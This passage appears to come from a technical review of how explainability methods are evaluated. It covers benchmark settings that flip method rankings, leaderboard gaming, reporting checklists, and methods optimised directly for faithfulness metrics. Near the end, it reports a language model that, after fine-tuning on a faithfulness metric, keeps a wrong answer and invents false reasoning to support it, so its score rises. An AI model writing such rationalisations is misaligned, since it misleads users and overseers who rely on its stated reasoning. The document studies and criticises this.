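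We find this reply mostly convincing, but it depends on the failure being real. The model must work as the answer key describes, the key must describe the same thing as the explanation, and the method must have had reasonable settings. For example, gradient saliency "fails" the suppressor benchmark even though it reports the classifier's weights correctly. Clark and colleagues accept that their benchmark may be too strict and could lead someone to reject a method that is fit for its purpose. Even a real failure refutes only the claim that the method works in general. The method may still work on the particular model someone wants to explain, but that would need its own evidence.

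A test is closer to real use when evaluators plant features in their own data. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the actual model, evaluators train models that must use known features and check that the planned explanation method highlights them. For an X-ray classifier, they would use the same architecture and images, and plant faults like the ones the hospital worries about, including faint ones. They should also include a control model that sees the same faults but does not use them, since the dog photographs show how easily a method can pass without such a control.

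## Comparing methods and reporting the result

After choosing a claim, picking a metric that tests it and checking the metric on planted features, an evaluator still has to choose settings, such as a deletion test's replacement value and step size. Published studies differ on both, so an evaluator could pick the settings that make a favoured method win.

### How the settings can decide the winner

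Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on MNIST digits by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. They replaced the removed pixels with uniform noise in one run and with a blur in the other.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

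LRP moved from last place to first when only the replacement pixels changed. Both replacements are common in the literature, so a reviewer who saw only one column would have no reason to object.

Wickstrøm and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this. In intra-manipulation, someone searches for the settings that give one method its best score. In inter-manipulation, they search for the settings that maximise the favoured method's score minus the sum of the other methods' scores (with the signs arranged so that higher is better). This search can succeed by raising the favoured method's score, lowering the others' scores, or both.

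The searches use only settings that other researchers already use. The main experiments used three step sizes, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur) and either normalised the attributions or didn't, which makes 18 combinations. Localisation metrics are harder to manipulate because they usually have one setting or none.

Intra-manipulation lowered every method's score by about two thirds or more on all four datasets. Part of the drop is probably an effect of scale. Doubling the step size halves the number of points on the curve, and the area apparently isn't divided by that number, since some MNIST scores exceed 50 while the starting curve has only 28 steps. A change of scale affects all the methods alike, so the inter-manipulation results are more informative. The table lists which method ranked first under each choice of settings.

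| Dataset | Starting settings | Chosen to favour LRP | Chosen to favour gradient saliency | Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient saliency | LRP | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency |
| Fashion MNIST | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | LRP | LRP | Gradient saliency | Kernel SHAP |
| ImageNet | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency |

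Any of the three methods could rank first on the X-rays, but gradient saliency always ranked first on Fashion MNIST and ImageNet. The search put a trailing method in first place in three of eight attempts, so manipulation is a real risk but doesn't always work. A suitable setting may still have existed in the other five attempts, because the search maximises a difference in scores, not a rank.

### Ranking across all the settings

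As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The evaluator ranks the methods under every setting in the feasible set A and averages the ranks:

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

Here M is the number of methods, and R_m(a) is the rank of method m under setting a, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest. For a deletion score, a low result is good. (The paper gives 1 as the worst possible value, but with three methods the formula cannot exceed 0.67.)

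The paper contains full MNIST scores for five settings, which are enough for a small example.

| Setting | LRP | Gradient saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blur | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chosen to favour gradient saliency | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean Resilience Rank, these five | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
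| Mean Resilience Rank, all 18 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Gradient saliency is easily the best method across the five settings but the worst across all 18. The five are not a fair sample, because three of them came from a search for manipulated results. But a researcher who wanted gradient saliency to win could present these five as a robustness check. The remedy therefore replaces the choice of one setting with the choice of a set, and it works only if researchers fix that set before seeing the scores. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. They also note that the computation grows quickly and that the ranks depend on which methods are compared.

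Averaged over the four datasets, LRP scored 0.29 (standard deviation 0.14), Kernel SHAP 0.31 (0.31) and gradient saliency 0.41 (0.30). Given this variation, we would not choose between LRP and Kernel SHAP on these scores. An average rank also combines results that answer different questions about the model. If the intended use determines which question matters, the result for that question is more relevant than the average.

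### What the large benchmarks found

A shared benchmark fixes some of these choices in advance, so the person testing their own method doesn't make them. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) provides one for tabular data. It includes seven real datasets and one synthetic dataset, with a trained logistic regression and a trained neural network for each, as well as six attribution methods and eleven metrics. The metrics cover faithfulness, stability and fairness, which here means that explanations are equally good for different groups of people. The benchmark also includes a method that assigns random scores, for comparison.

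The table shows some results for the logistic regression on HELOC, a credit dataset. The prediction gap is similar to comprehensiveness, but it perturbs the top-ranked features instead of deleting them.

| Method | Rank correlation with the answer key | Prediction gap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.039 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Gradient × input | 0.291 | 0.046 |
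| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |

Gradient saliency can match the key perfectly only if the key orders features by the model's coefficients, that is, by the effect of a unit change. SHAP and gradient × input instead report each feature's total contribution, so they can describe the model correctly and still score badly. This could explain why SHAP looks only slightly better than random. Integrated gradients probably scores well because the benchmark uses the version that doesn't multiply by the input. The prediction gap doesn't independently confirm the ranking, because the effect of adding noise to a feature also depends on its coefficient.

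Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, applied five metrics to images and film reviews, using nine image networks and five language models. Their results for a ResNet50 show why every comparison should include random importance scores. On the average fall in confidence when the most important pixels are removed first, Grad-CAM scored 0.628 and integrated gradients 0.709. Both would seem good if random scores had not reached 0.599. A second metric, the gap between the curves for removing the least and the most important pixels first, separated the methods from chance much better, with 0.008 for random scores, 0.377 for integrated gradients and 0.424 for Grad-CAM. It also reversed the ranking of the two methods.

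Across all pairs of model and method, the correlation between these two metrics was only 0.29. The second metric correlated more strongly (0.58) with a consensus score, which measures how closely an explanation for one network resembles the average explanation over several networks. Correlation with this score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an edge detector produces the same map for every network and would therefore get a perfect consensus score.

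*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest of these comparisons, a benchmark called LATEC. It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics on photographs and medical images, three-dimensional scans, and point clouds (shapes stored as sets of points). Klein and colleagues measured agreement by testing whether the ranks that different metrics of the same property gave one method varied significantly less than random ranks would. The ranks did so in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP and two other SHAP variants on images, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input and two further methods. Metrics can also agree that a method is poor, and Klein and colleagues advise against Kernel SHAP for images because of its low faithfulness and robustness.

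Their ranking scheme shows this disagreement. They take the median score for each combination of model and dataset, average these medians, rank the methods separately on each metric, and report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. The standard deviation is useful for attention-based methods because they ranked near the top on some metrics and near the bottom on others, which a mean rank in the middle would hide.

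Expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, consistently ranked near the top for faithfulness and robustness. None of the 18 earlier studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed had included it. They also found that SmoothGrad and VarGrad did not substantially improve faithfulness, contrary to the ROAR results of Hooker and colleagues. Their complexity results were less believable, because the compact heatmaps of Grad-CAM and its relatives scored as more complex than scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the metrics treating every pixel separately, and advise using them with caution.

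Klein and colleagues report that rankings usually carry over between datasets and architectures of the same kind. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They ranked eight methods on image networks and counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong. Only two of 18 comparisons between architectures and five of 18 between datasets showed a strong correlation. None of the nine comparisons between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first showed one. ROAD, the filling method designed to make those two orders agree, produced no strong correlations in the four cases they tried.

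The two studies measure different things, which may explain much of the conflict. LATEC compares up to 17 widely differing methods on many metrics, while Duan and colleagues use one kind of removal test on eight methods, several of them closely related. With only eight methods, a few changes in order among nearly equal ones sharply lower the rank correlation. The study by Duan and colleagues is the more relevant warning for someone choosing between two similar methods.

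Duan and colleagues combine their 26 test cases into a single leaderboard, called Meta-Rank. If method p beats method q in a share P of the cases, the difference between their scores should be

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A method that wins 20 of 26 cases against another should lead it by log(20/6), or about 1.2. Gradient × input came first with 2.32, ahead of integrated gradients with 2.07. But on the HELOC data, it had done hardly better than random scores. The benchmarks therefore don't support a general recommendation, even for methods that appear in several of them.

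Newer benchmarks tend to claim less. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic datasets with hand-built neural networks so that each test checks one known behaviour, and it does not claim to rank methods definitively. In their 2026 tabular benchmark, Pereira and colleagues found that feature ablation, the tabular counterpart of occlusion, often scored almost perfectly on one faithfulness metric. They attribute this to the metric replacing feature values in much the same way as feature ablation does. On their other faithfulness metric, feature ablation scored about the same as LIME and Kernel SHAP.

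| Benchmark | What it fixes | What the user must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI | Tabular data, trained models, metric code | Which metric matches the claim |
| M4 | Image and text data, public models, five metrics | Whether an average over the metrics means anything |
| LATEC | Three kinds of visual data, 20 metrics, a ranking scheme | Whether the best method is good enough to use |
| Meta-Rank | 26 image test cases, two removal orders, a scoring formula | Whether the cases resemble the user's own |
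| *XAI-Units* | Synthetic data and networks with known attributions | Whether the results carry over to trained models |

LATEC and Meta-Rank rank the methods only against one another, not against random scores (third row), so the top method could in principle still be poor.

### When a public leaderboard becomes the target

OpenXAI and Meta-Rank both accept new methods on their leaderboards. This openness lets others check the results, but it also gives developers the models, data and metric code that the ranking depends on. A developer can then try many versions of a method and submit the one that scores best. This can happen without cheating, because each small adjustment looks like ordinary development. The published score will tend to overstate how well the method works on other models, and if the metrics share a flaw, the methods that exploit it most will have an advantage.

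We know of no documented case of someone gaming an explainability leaderboard. The risk is still worth guarding against, because the Wickstrøm results show how much a search over only 18 ordinary settings can change. Organisers could keep some models and inputs secret, replace them from time to time, and ask entrants how many versions they tried.

### A sound protocol

For a comparison outside a benchmark, we would recommend these steps:

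1. Before computing any scores, write down the claim, the metric, every setting, and what difference would count as a win. If several settings are equally defensible, list them all and run them all.
2. Use more than one architecture, and train each several times from different random seeds. Saved checkpoints from one training run are no substitute. Duan and colleagues found that rankings barely changed between checkpoints but often changed between architectures.
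3. Include random scores, a constant map and, for images, an edge detector and a random compact region. A method that can't beat these has not earned a place in the ranking.
4. Give an uncertainty interval for the difference between methods on the same inputs, and let it reflect the variation between models.
5. Report the result for each metric and setting before any average, including those that reverse the ranking.

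The fourth step is easy to get wrong, because a confidence interval computed on one trained model does not cover the variation between training runs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that method A beats method B by 0.020 on 1,000 images, using one trained model, with a standard error of 0.002. The 95% interval runs from 0.016 to 0.024, so A seems clearly better for that model. After training on five different seeds, the differences are 0.02, 0.01, −0.03, 0.04 and −0.01. Their mean is 0.006, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.04, which includes zero. OpenXAI's standard errors also describe only the variation over test records for a fixed model. Pereira and colleagues similarly drew their test samples once, with one random seed, which made the comparison between methods fair but left the effect of the draw unknown.

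The first step rests on general reasoning about selective reporting. We know of no study that has tested whether fixing the settings in advance makes comparisons of explanation methods more reliable. Fixing them also doesn't stop someone from choosing settings that they already know, from published results, favour their method. Asking a person with no stake in the outcome to choose the settings would help.

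Reporting more metrics helps only if they test different things. Ten removal tests that use the same unsuitable replacement value, for example, would all share the same error. Schiller and colleagues argue that faithfulness should not be the sole criterion, partly because earlier work casts doubt on the metrics used to measure it.

### The XAI Evaluation Card

In May 2026, Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed the XAI Evaluation Card, a form meant to accompany any study that introduces a metric. It is modelled on existing documentation for AI models and datasets. The table condenses their card for deletion area.

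| Field | Entry for deletion area |
|---|---|
| Metric name | Deletion area under the curve |
| Target property | Faithfulness: whether the model needs the highlighted features to stay confident |
| Grounding level | Functionally-grounded, so no people take part |
| Evaluation context | Attributions for single inputs, on images or text; the model must output probabilities or logits |
| Assumptions | Removing important features lowers the output; the replacement value is meaningful and doesn't break the model |
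| Implementation | Yes, with a link to public code |
| Validation evidence | Very sensitive to the replacement value; moderate to high computing cost |
| Gaming risk | A method could pick features whose removal makes the input look unnatural |
| Known failure cases | Correlated features: the model may fall back on a copy of the removed one |
| Relationship to other metrics | Similar to comprehensiveness; often used with insertion; may disagree with faithfulness correlation |
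| Disagreement handling | Prefer deletion to insertion if the user must know which features the model needs |
| Limitations | May measure robustness to missing data instead of faithfulness; not for use without insertion or a correction for out-of-distribution inputs |

In the gaming-risk field, the reviewer records how a method could score well without improving the property that the metric targets. In the example, a heatmap could highlight pixels that look like adversarial noise once masked. The model's confidence would collapse because the picture had become strange, but the heatmap would get credit for finding important evidence. Metric papers rarely discuss this kind of weakness. A reviewer can test for it by building such a heatmap and checking its score.

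The field on disagreement is also useful because the author must link the choice between metrics to a purpose. In the example, deletion is the preferred metric for safety audits that look for the features a model needs.

However, the card describes a metric in general and has no field for the exact settings of a particular run. The example lists zeros, average values and blurring as possible replacements but doesn't specify one. The same completed card could accompany both MNIST comparisons at the start of this section, even though LRP came last in one and first in the other. The card also has no field for whether high or low scores are better, although its own example reverses the usual direction.

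Gipiškis and Kurasova base the form on eleven surveys of explanation metrics published between 2021 and 2025. They found five recurring problems:

- Authors introduce metrics without declaring which property they measure.
- They report results without the context in which the results hold.
- Few original proposals test how sensitive or stable the metric is.
- Authors rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
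- Many metrics have no public code.

One of the surveys counted nearly a hundred metrics, including several with the same name but different definitions. Of the surveys that report which kind of evaluation dominates the field, most report technical proxies, but one reports studies of how people perform with AI. These findings may differ partly because the surveys covered different papers.

Gipiškis and Kurasova call the card a minimal standard. It doesn't settle which properties an explanation should have, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. They expect adoption to be difficult and suggest starting with workshops. Authors there could let a language model fill in the factual fields but would write the judgements, such as gaming risk, themselves. Gipiškis and Kurasova present no evidence yet that completed cards improve evaluations.

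### The reporting checklist of July 2026

Sarpong and Commey approach the problem from the other side, with a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. The card documents the metric, while most of the checklist documents the explanation:

- The question: the model and the exact output explained, what counts as a feature and how the display alters the scores, and the baseline.
- The method: how it treats absent features, its path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and its approximation error, random seeds and variance.
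- The evidence: at least one randomisation test, at least one metric each for faithfulness and stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

They offer it as a proposal and not as a standard the field has agreed on.

The checklist's first worked example explains a credit-risk model with SHAP. It specifies the 14 columns, 1,000 reference records and an infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. It also includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects how SHAP divides attribution between them. This is far more detail than most studies report, and it fits in a paragraph. But the example has no stability metric, so it fails the checklist's ninth item.

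The second example, integrated gradients on an image classifier, reports an insertion area of 0.74 but doesn't specify the starting image for the insertion test. The blur it lists is the baseline for integrated gradients, and the insertion test could start from a different image. Neither example includes the score of a random explanation, and the checklist doesn't require one, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good.

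An evaluator could use both forms and add what they leave out: the metric's settings, whether higher or lower scores are better, every setting tried, and the results for random scores. For the MNIST comparison, the evaluator would add that lower is better, that LRP came last with uniform noise and first with blur, that its mean rank across 18 settings was the best of the three methods, and that nobody tested a random ranking.

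## Optimising an explanation method for a metric

A developer who wants a good score can try different settings for the metric, or fix the settings and search over explanations. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why the second approach isn't standard. Researchers usually start from an idea of importance, such as the gradient, build a method on it, and then report its comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If these scores measure the quality of an explanation, it would be simpler to search for the explanation that maximises them.

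The usual objection to optimising an explanation method for a metric is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. A search for high-scoring explanations might find ones that merely fit one formula, or that pick out words whose deletion happens to disrupt the model's prediction, without describing the model any better.

### Solvable metrics

An explanation e* solves a metric m on an input x if no other explanation of x scores better:

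$$m(x, e^*) \ge m(x, e) \quad \text{for every } e$$

The sign is reversed for a metric where lower is better. Some existing methods solve a metric by construction. For example, occlusion always scores 1.0 on a metric that correlates a method's scores with the effect of deleting each word alone. The third faithfulness metric in the ferret library is of this type, so a high score on it shows little more than how closely a method resembles occlusion.

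Just as someone can optimise an explanation method for a metric, they can define, for any method, a metric on which it always comes first, such as closeness to that method's own output. Zhou and Shah call this a duality between definitions and evaluations. Coming first on a metric is therefore evidence of quality only if there is an independent reason to trust the metric.

### Searching for the best explanation

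Zhou and Shah chose comprehensiveness minus sufficiency as their target, with both averaged over every cut-off from no words to all L words. The model's confidence in the full text appears in both and cancels out, which leaves

$$\Delta(x,e) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(T_l) - f(x \setminus T_l)\big]$$

Here T_l is the text made of the l highest-ranked words, and x∖T_l is the text without them. Only the order of the words matters, so an exhaustive search would try L! orders. For a sentence of 19 words, the average length in their data, that is about 10¹⁷. But each term depends only on which words are in the top l, so a program can score a ranking before it is complete. Beam search takes advantage of this:

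1. Try every word as the most important one and compute the first term for each.
2. Keep the B best of these partial rankings (the beams).
3. Extend each one with every remaining word as the next most important, and add the new term to its score.
4. Keep the best B again, and repeat until every word has a place.
5. Return the ranking with the highest total.

With 100 beams, a 19-word sentence requires about 15,700 partial rankings. The result is only a ranking, so it doesn't show how much more one word matters than the next.

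Zhou and Shah ran the search on a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
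| Gradient saliency | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search was also slightly faster than LIME, at 4.37 seconds per explanation against 4.75. With a single beam, which means taking the best next word each time, it reached a score of 0.697 in 0.38 seconds. LIME does not use the metric and gets 90% of the best score, so optimising brought a clear but modest gain over the strongest comparison method.

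### Checks for overfitting

Zhou and Shah first scored the same explanations on four other metrics.

| Method | Deleting the top word changes the class (higher is better) | Share of words deleted before the class changes (lower is better) | Deletion correlation (higher is better) | Insertion correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
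| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Gradient saliency | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random scores | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Beam search ranked first on the second metric and third on both the first and third metrics. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because all four metrics delete words from the same sentences and run the same model. The second metric also uses the same sequence of shortened texts as comprehensiveness.

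Random scores did best on the last metric, which adds words from the least important to the most important and measures how steadily confidence rises. A good ranking puts words that count against the verdict at the bottom, so they are added first, and confidence falls before it rises. For the positive review "Boring but masterful", the correct ranking adds "boring", then "but", then "masterful". With made-up numbers, confidence goes from 0.5 to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.8, which gives a rank correlation of 0.4. A wrong ranking that adds "but", then "masterful", then "boring" might give 0.5, 0.55, 0.95 and 0.8, which scores 0.8.

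An earlier attempt to fix the metric ignored words with negative scores. Zhou and Shah point out that a method could then lower all its scores until only the top word was non-negative, and get a perfect correlation whenever deleting that word reduces confidence. They conclude that the metric is not a good measure of quality.

Their second check tested whether the search's score depended on words that matter only in one particular shortened text. If it did, small changes to the ranking would ruin the score. They added random noise to each word's rank, with a standard deviation of up to 4 places. The search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of other methods but was still the best at the highest noise level. This suggests that the score didn't depend on such words, but it doesn't rule out a more general weakness, since the model could react strangely to ungrammatical fragments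 whatever the exact order of deletion.

The third check used planted words. Zhou and Shah gave the sentences random labels and then, depending on the label, added a word, added a whole sentence, or replaced common words such as "a" and "the". The table shows the precision of the top-ranked words.

| Method | Added word, both classes | Added sentence, both classes | Added sentence, positive class only | Replaced words, both classes |
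|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The search has a clear lead only in the third column, where the test resembles its target metric. Deleting the planted sentence from a positive review makes the review look negative, so finding that sentence raises comprehensiveness. When both classes have planted sentences, deleting one produces a text that belongs to neither class, and the lead disappears. Gradient saliency does slightly better than the search in that case, although it scored less than a third as high on the target metric.

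Zhou and Shah say their findings "largely dispel" the concerns about overfitting and recommend the search to practitioners. The results support the claim that optimising did no obvious harm on this model, but give much less support to the idea that the higher score made the explanations better, because the search did about as well as LIME on planted words.

### Answers the method cannot see

Zhou and Shah explain why the planted test behaves differently. Removal metrics need only the model, the input and the explanation. The explanation method has access to all three, so it can compute its own score and improve it. In a planted test, only the evaluator knows which words carry the label, just as the correct label is hidden from a classifier when someone measures its accuracy. The test is unsolvable in the sense that the method can't compute its score, and so can't search for the explanation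 that maximises it.

This protects a single search but not a whole development process. A developer who tries 50 versions of a method against the same answer key will gradually fit the method to that key too. Arras and colleagues, for example, used their key to choose each method's settings. The protection also works only for mechanisms that someone can plant.

### Training a network on the removal curves

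Beam search starts afresh for every input, and ranking all 50,000 pixels of a photograph this way would take far too long. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to produce the ranking in one pass. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the model unchanged and attaches a second network, which takes the model's internal activity and returns a heatmap. Each training step works like this:

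1. Compute the heatmap for a training image.
2. Draw a random number k between 1 and the number of pixels.
3. Keep the k highest-scoring pixels and replace the others with zeros, a blur or noise, also chosen at random.
4. Run the original model on the result and record its confidence in the class it first predicted.
5. Adjust the second network to raise this confidence.

The loss for one step is

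$$\ell = -f_c\big(\omega(x, \mathrm{top}_k(a+g))\big)$$

where a is the heatmap, ω replaces the pixels outside the top k, and f_c is the confidence. The random noise g makes the network try different selections. Every k is equally likely, so the average confidence is the area under the insertion curve. Picking the top k pixels has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation of this step to compute the adjustments.

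Møller and colleagues say that optimising insertion and optimising deletion are equivalent if both use the same replacement. This is true of their formula for deletion, which removes the least important pixels first and so gives the insertion curve in reverse, but not of the usual deletion curve, which removes the most important pixels first. The training therefore rewards heatmaps whose top pixels are enough for the prediction, even if the model could make the same prediction without them.

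They tested Ra-NEM against eight other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area.

| Network | Ra-NEM | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier method of the same type) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

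Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494, but came fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts a heatmap without testing that heatmap on the new image. Five further training runs on ResNet50 gave scores between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the published 0.607 but above RISE's score.

Two other results are more informative about overfitting. The first is the share of the image that must be replaced with zeros, starting with the most important pixels, before the predicted class changes. For ResNet50 it was 17% with Ra-NEM, 24% with RISE and 31% with integrated gradients. This is a removal test, but it rewards finding pixels the model needs, which the training did not do directly. The second result comes from training Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with only noise as the replacement, which Møller and colleagues did as a comparison. It scored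 0.465 on the main metric, which uses zeros and a blur, compared with 0.468 after training with all three replacements. The network had evidently learned more than the peculiarities of one replacement.

The remaining checks provide weaker evidence for Ra-NEM. It had the best average robustness to small changes in the input, at 0.152 against 0.189 for an information-bottleneck method (lower is better). But Ra-NEM's average includes a vision transformer, for which the other method has no result. On the three networks they share, Ra-NEM scores 0.184 and the other method 0.189. Ra-NEM also passed a parameter randomisation test, but it was almost certain to pass. The second network takes its input from the model's internal activity, and random parameters scramble that input whether or not the original heatmap was right.

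Møller and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly optimised deletion and insertion curves before. Zhou and Shah's search comes very close, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency averaged over all cut-offs amount to these curves, as they note. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already introduced a local search for explanations, which was the only method in its tests that consistently beat random search. The new part of Ra-NEM is a loss that can train a network, which can then explain another image in a few milliseconds.

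### Combining many metrics in one objective

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, aim at ten faithfulness metrics at once, including deletion, insertion and a version of infidelity. They begin by running up to 14 existing methods on each input. They discard near-duplicates and any explanation that falls in roughly the bottom 13% to 22% on any of the ten metrics. A new network then trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

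$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correlation}}$$

The first loss is small when the network imitates the explanations that survived. The second is small when removing groups of features with higher total scores changes the model's output more. The weight α starts near 1 and falls towards 0, so the network learns by imitation first.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible correlation for every collection of groups is also optimal on all ten metrics. The proof assumes that such an explanation exists, but often none does. Suppose words A and B are each enough for the verdict, so removing one changes nothing but removing both lowers confidence by 0.8. Removing C lowers it by 0.1, whether or not one of the others is also removed. Removing C has a larger effect than removing B, so C must have a higher score than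 B. But removing A and B together has a larger effect than removing A and C together, so B must have a higher score than C. No set of scores satisfies both conditions.

DeepFaith had the best average rank on all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though it tied for first on two of them. All ten metrics were used to select the explanations it was trained to imitate, so none was independent of the training. Its rank also varied widely between metrics. For a vision transformer that classifies retinal scans, it had the best average rank of 15 methods (3.4), but it came first on only one metric and tenth on one of the correlation metrics that its second loss targets. Training on that loss alone failed to converge.

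Some of the ten metrics are nearly the same. Region perturbation is the average fall in the model's confidence as the top features are removed, and deletion is the average confidence that remains. For a given set of inputs, the two should add up to about the model's original confidence, so a method that does well on one also does well on the other and gets credit twice for the same result.

For two networks on ImageNet, this sum is about 0.69 and 0.74 for every comparison method, but 0.77 and 0.78 for DeepFaith. The most likely explanation is that DeepFaith's scores come from a different set of photographs, on which the networks were more confident. LIME and Kernel SHAP also ran with only 10 samples each, far too few for images with 196 patches. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how much DeepFaith improves on well-run existing methods.

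### Whether gains carry over in language models

A language model that explains its own answers is both the model being explained and the explanation method, so optimising the explanations also changes the model. Some researchers change the model on purpose to improve its explanation scores, as in *X-SHIELD* (Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, 2025). *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework called FaithMATE to study how optimising a model's written reasoning for one metric affects its scores on others.

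For each question, they sampled 40 pieces of reasoning from the model, scored them on one metric, and picked the best and the worst. They then fine-tuned the model, either to imitate the best one or to prefer it to the worst. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two sets of multiple-choice questions and six metrics:

- Early answering: cut off the last part of the reasoning. Confidence in the original answer should fall.
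- Adding a mistake: replace a word in the reasoning with its opposite. Confidence should fall.
- Filler: replace the reasoning with dots. Confidence should fall.
- Paraphrasing: reword the first part of the reasoning. Confidence should stay the same.
- CC-SHAP: check that the words in the question that matter for the answer also matter for the reasoning.
- Unlearning: train the model to forget the content of one step at a time, and count the steps for which the answer changes.

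The target metric improved in 55 of 60 cases. The table shows how many of 12 combinations of model, question set and training method improved on each metric. CC-SHAP was not used as a target because it took too long to compute.

| Target | Early answering | Mistake | Filler | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Mistake | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
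| Filler | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Paraphrasing | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

If training had no systematic effect on a metric, about 6 of 12 cases would improve by chance. Most gains carried over to some extent, but optimising for mistakes made paraphrasing worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because paraphrasing rewards an answer that stays the same when the reasoning changes, while the other three text-editing metrics reward one that changes. The conflict was even clearer when they merged a Llama model trained on early answering with one trained on filler. The early answering score rose from 0.12 in the original model to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38, but the paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal value of 0.

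They recommend unlearning as the most reliable target. Its advantage is smaller than their summary suggests, because they left out one poorly performing combination for this target but kept it for the others. With that combination included, as in the table, optimising for unlearning improved the four text-editing metrics in 36 of 48 cases (75%), while optimising for one of those four improved the other three in 96 of 144 (67%). Unlearning also takes about 20 minutes per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for early answering.

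Their examples show what the training rewarded. Asked which wheel would stop a car fastest, one model chose wet brake pads, although its reasoning favoured dry ones. After training, it gave the same wrong answer but wrote that water acts as a bonding agent and increases friction. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92 because the reasoning now supported the answer. In eight other cases, where only the mistake metric rose sharply, training had mainly made the reasoning shorter. Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of the six metrics is valid, so improving all of them would show that the proxies agree, but not necessarily that the explanation is more faithful.

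### Optimising on some metrics and judging on others

A held-out metric plays no part in building, selecting or tuning a method. It is most useful when it tests the same claim as the target metric by different means. If it tests another claim, a lower score may be a legitimate trade-off, as with mistakes and paraphrasing. A higher score adds no new evidence if the metric is nearly a copy of the target. The three-part form in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* helps to judge how different two metrics are. Two metrics are closely related if they use the same comparison inputs and differ only in how they turn the results into a number.

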